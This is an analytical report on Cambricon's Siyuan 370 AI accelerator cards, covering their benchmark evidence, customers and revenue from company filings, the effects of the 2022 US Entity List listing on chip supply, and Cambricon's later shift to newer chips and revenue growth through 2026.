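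*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a large training experiment with DeepLink's software, but it identifies the chips only as A, B, C and D, so nobody can assign its measurements to the 370. The researchers trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four types. This mixed cluster was up to 16.37% faster than training on a single type of chip would suggest. They also trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type, and its training error differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the chip. *H2* lists up to 96 GB of memory for chip A and 512 TFLOPS in FP16 for chip C, which rules out the MLU370 cards for those two.

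### No shared benchmark

The industry benchmark MLPerf would be a better basis for comparison because it sets common tasks for all participants. Its training tests measure how quickly a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. There is no known MLPerf result for an MLU370 card, but confirming that none exists would require checking every round. Cambricon's rival Biren did take part, and Gwennap reports in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that its BR104 was the only chip besides Nvidia's then-new H100 to beat the A100 in inference round 2.1.

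None of these tests and ports includes an independent speed measurement for the X8. Cambricon's comparison of the card with a 350 W RTX GPU therefore has no outside confirmation, and no measurement shows whether the advertised 256 TOPS is for one of the card's chips or both. Such results might be in FlagPerf, a benchmark collection from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, or on the hardware pages of Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework.

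## What filings and government records show about customers and supply

Some of Cambricon's customers have also tested the MLU370 cards, but the published results come from Cambricon. According to Gao's summary of the company's 2021 annual report, Cambricon was working closely with several departments of internet companies such as Alibaba, and the 370 cards had exceeded customers' expectations in image, speech and text recognition. Gao also reports from it that the X4 had outperformed competing products in several tasks at China Merchants Bank, and that Cambricon had teamed up with server makers and been shortlisted for a large purchase of AI equipment by telecom operators.

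None of this amounts to a sale. A customer that likes a card in a trial may still buy from Nvidia, whose cards already run its software, and a shortlisted supplier may not win any orders. The bank was also not a neutral tester, because its investment arm ran two funds that were among Cambricon's largest shareholders, according to the quarterly report that Cambricon (寒武纪, 2022) published in April 2022.

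China Telecom's cloud service, CTyun, rents out virtual servers with S4 cards. This is better evidence of a purchase, because a cloud company has to acquire cards before it can rent them out. The smallest server has 16 processor cores and one card, and the largest has 84 cores and four cards. The product page does not show how many cards China Telecom owns, or whether they came from the purchase for which Cambricon was shortlisted.

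### What the 2021 figures include

Gao puts Cambricon's 2021 revenue at 721 million yuan, of which 215 million came from AI chips and accelerator cards. Most of that 215 million came from the Siyuan 220, a small chip for equipment outside data centres, rather than from data-centre cards like the 370. In a reply to the Shanghai exchange, 寒武纪 (2022) put revenue from cloud chips and cards at only 40.1 million yuan. Adding the 175.2 million yuan from the 220's product line gives 215 million. Comparing this total with the same sum for 2020 gives growth of 101.01%, exactly the rate in Gao's article.

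Little of the 40 million can have come from the 370, because it began to ship in volume only in 2022. Revenue from cloud chips and cards fell by 54% in 2021. Cambricon said this was because the older Siyuan 270 was near the end of its life while customers were still adapting their systems to the 370.

Cambricon sold far more chips in the computing clusters it builds for Chinese cities than it sold directly. A cluster in Kunshan, near Shanghai, brought in 450 million yuan in December 2021, or 62% of the year's revenue. About 293 million yuan of that paid for Cambricon's own chips and cards, some sold separately and some built into training servers. That is seven times what it earned from direct sales of cloud chips and cards.

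Some of the first 370s may have gone to Kunshan. Cambricon told the exchange that it won the Kunshan contract partly because it could supply both a training chip and an inference chip made on a 7 nm process. The inference chip was presumably the 370, but the breakdown of the contract does not list which chips Cambricon delivered.

### Who bought in 2022

In the first nine months of 2022, Cambricon's cloud product line earned 207.6 million yuan, more than three times as much as a year earlier. In its December 2022 reply to the exchange, Cambricon lists the five largest buyers:

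| Buyer | Purchases (million yuan) | Share of cloud line |
|---|---|---|
| Company G (name withheld) | 66.1 | 31.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 34.2 | 16.5% |
| Beijing Zhongke Yida, a computer wholesaler | 33.1 | 16.0% |
| Zhongke Kekong, a server maker | 31.3 | 15.1% |
| Company L (name withheld) | 22.2 | 10.7% |

Company L is almost certainly Beijing Kuanrui Technology. The May reply gives Kuanrui's 2021 purchases as 8,336,300 yuan, the same amount the December reply gives for Company L. Of the five, only Alibaba Cloud is clearly an end user. Zhongke Yida and Zhongke Kekong probably resold much of what they bought, so their orders don't show who ran the hardware.

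Alibaba is the best example of a customer that bought after a trial. Its direct purchases in 2021 must have been below 2.9 million yuan, the amount spent by Cambricon's fifth-largest cloud customer, because Alibaba was not in the top five. In the first nine months of 2022, it spent 34.2 million yuan (about $5 million). Cambricon links its business with Alibaba Cloud to the launch of the X8 but doesn't say how much of that spending was on 370 cards.

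The 370's total sales are just as hard to isolate, because Cambricon combines its revenue with the 290's. Chips and cards brought in 48.6 million yuan of the cloud line's revenue, and training servers brought in the other 159.1 million, with both chips included in each figure. The 370 probably accounted for a good part of the chip and card revenue, since Cambricon credits it with raising the gross margin on those products (the share of revenue left after production costs) to 69.9%. Most of the training servers probably contained the 290, because Cambricon launched its first such server in 2020, before the 370 existed. If so, the 370 earned tens of millions of yuan in those nine months, excluding any 370s inside clusters.

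Sales then slowed sharply. In February 2023, Cambricon forecast 2022 revenue of 218 to 226 million yuan for the cloud line. That left 10 to 18 million for the last quarter, down from an average of 69 million in each of the first three. US sanctions cannot explain most of the drop, since they took effect two weeks before the end of the year. Cambricon may instead have used its chips for a cluster in Nanjing, after winning the 501 million yuan contract in October 2022.

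The broker's report *寒武纪（688256.SH）* gives final 2022 revenue as 729 million yuan, up 1.1%, and attributes the growth to the 290 and 370. It reports a net loss of 1.26 billion yuan, which it attributes to research spending and disappointing sales of some products.

In the same February filing, Cambricon says it was discussing technical adaptation and business terms with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two of China's largest banks, ICBC and China Construction Bank. For Tencent and the two banks, the filing is evidence only of talks, which is not enough to list them as customers.

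### The Entity List rule

On 16 December 2022 the United States put Cambricon on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) names ten companies with Cambricon in their names: the parent company in Beijing and units in Shanghai, Nanjing (two), Anhui, Xi'an, Kunshan, Suzhou, Xiong'an and Hong Kong. It also lists Nanjing Aixi Information Technology, which is probably connected to Cambricon because it shares its name with a partnership through which Cambricon's employees hold shares. The Institute of Computing Technology, whose researchers later helped test the S4, is on the list too.

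The bureau's stated reason for all 21 AI chip organisations in the group is that they had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". It adds that they are, or have close ties to, government organisations that support the Chinese military and defence industry. The bureau names no purchase, customer or chip of Cambricon's in the text, so the text is not evidence that the military used the 370.

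The listing has three main effects:

- Suppliers need a licence to send Cambricon anything that falls under US export regulations, including ordinary components.
- Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", so they refuse a licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise.
- A footnote in Cambricon's entry applies the foreign direct product rule, which extends the first two restrictions to many goods made outside the United States.

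The footnote matters most for a company without its own factories. Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave the United States, but a wafer made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers such a wafer if it is made with "substantial U.S. technology, tools, or other inputs", according to *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule. TSMC uses American machines throughout its production lines. The rule doesn't mention TSMC, but from that day TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Cambricon and had little prospect of getting one.

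The short transition allowed goods already on board a carrier on 16 December to continue to their destination, but did not exempt unfinished wafers in a factory.

### Why a slower chip would not have helped

The 370's speed had nothing to do with these restrictions. The Commerce Department had issued a separate rule for fast chips in October 2022, which covered exports to China whoever the buyer was. To fall under its main limit, a chip had to score at least 4,800 when its peak speed in TOPS was multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The 370's highest score is:

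256 TOPS × 8 bits = 2,048

By the same calculation, Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992. Even if an X8 card could reach 512 TOPS and counted as a single chip, it would score only 4,096. The October rule also covered only chips whose links to other chips had a total bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, three times that of MLU-Link.

The Entity List rule, not the October rule's chip limit, therefore stopped TSMC from making the 370 for Cambricon. The Entity List rule applied equally to Cambricon's slowest chips, so redesigning the 370 to stay below a speed limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for Chinese customers, would not have restored access to TSMC.

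### Supply after December 2022

Cambricon also risked losing suppliers other than TSMC. In its February 2023 filing, the company says it bought chip design software and ready-made circuit designs mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm. It says the listing had had a limited effect on research and development so far, but warns that changing suppliers would cost money and could hurt its results. Cambricon does not say in the filing whether it could still obtain new 370s or when TSMC delivered the last ones.

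Cambricon could have kept selling the 370 from stock, at least for a while. Its inventories grew from 91 million yuan at the end of 2020 to 287 million a year later and 368 million by mid-2022. Its advance payments to suppliers also rose, from 85 million to 106 million yuan in the first quarter of 2022. The goods Cambricon sold in 2021 cost it 271 million yuan, and at that rate the mid-2022 inventory would have lasted about 16 months. But it also included other products, and the Nanjing cluster probably used up part of it. The build-up began too early to show that Cambricon was preparing for sanctions, and a company launching a new chip during a global shortage would stock up anyway.

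The inventory notes in Cambricon's annual reports from 2022 onwards could show what happened next, but only if they separate the 370 from other chips. Later totals are a poor guide because Cambricon was by then stocking up for newer products. When the exchange reviewed another Cambricon share sale in 2025, the auditor's reply included a 14-page chapter on advance payments and inventories.

Another possibility is that Cambricon had the 370 remade at SMIC, China's leading foundry. Each foundry has its own circuit layout rules, so Cambricon would have had to redo the physical design, replace parts such as the memory interface, and pay for a new set of masks, the templates for printing the circuit.

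The 370's small dies and LPDDR5 memory would suit production in China, where US export controls have restricted HBM supplies since December 2024.

TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon aimed to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, of which at most 300,000 would be its top models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. The remaining accelerators, at least 200,000, could include a remade 370. A newer inference chip is at least as likely, since Cambricon told the exchange in 2022 that it was already developing the 370's successor. No source says that SMIC has made the 370.

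The third possibility is that Cambricon dropped the 370 and concentrated on the 590. TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes the 590 on its N+2 process and says volume production began in the third quarter of 2024. However, it describes the 590 as an upgrade of the 290, Cambricon's training chip, and estimates that it performs 15–20% better. So the 590 is not a direct replacement for the 370, although customers can also use a training chip for inference.

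Cambricon's spending is evidence of a general shift to new chips. On 6 December 2022, ten days before the listing took effect, Cambricon still planned to spend 950 million yuan on a project that included designing for a 5 nm process, which no Chinese foundry offered. The project continued after the listing. 寒武纪's *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026), an account of how the company used money from its share sales, describes it only as an "advanced process" project, with 614 million yuan spent by the end of 2025. Cambricon has set aside a further 2.05 billion yuan for chips for large AI models. These figures are weak evidence about production of the 370, because money raised for research would not normally pay for making an existing chip.

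Cambricon's product list does not settle the matter either, because it is evidently not a reliable record of what the company was making. In October 2025 the list still ended with the 370, although by TrendForce's dating the 590 had been in volume production for about a year.

The simplest explanation, though still an inference, is that Cambricon sold the chip from stock and then moved on to newer ones. This would have required no redesign, and it fits the timing of the 590.

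### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Cambricon's revenue reached about 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, nine times the 2022 figure. In the first half of 2026, it rose 108% to about 6 billion yuan (Li, 2026, *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*). Third-quarter revenue was a record 3.53 billion yuan, bringing the nine-month total to 9.53 billion (Yicai Global, *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*).

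The timing suggests that the 590 drove much of this growth. Li counts seven consecutive profitable quarters through mid-2026, so the run began in the last quarter of 2024, just after the 590 entered volume production.

The 370 would have needed a large new supply to contribute much to Cambricon's revenue. Even a tenth of the revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be 953 million yuan, more than four times what the entire cloud line earned in the same months of 2022, when the 370 was new and TSMC could still make it. The totals may also include other companies' products. At Kunshan, about a quarter of Cambricon's revenue came from servers, software and other equipment it had bought from others.

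Supply has replaced demand as the main limit on Cambricon's sales. TrendForce expects a shortage of capacity at SMIC to constrain the company, because Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu also depend on SMIC's N+2 process. Restrictions on imported equipment make it hard for SMIC to expand, and TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of the chips from SMIC's more advanced processes work.

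Cambricon is nevertheless targeting at least 100 billion yuan in revenue for 2026 to 2028, Yicai Global reports. That would require averaging about 10 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026, nearly three times its quarterly record. Because wafers are so scarce, Cambricon has good reason to use them for the chips that earn the most per wafer, and the Siyuan 370, a 2021 design, is unlikely to be one of them.
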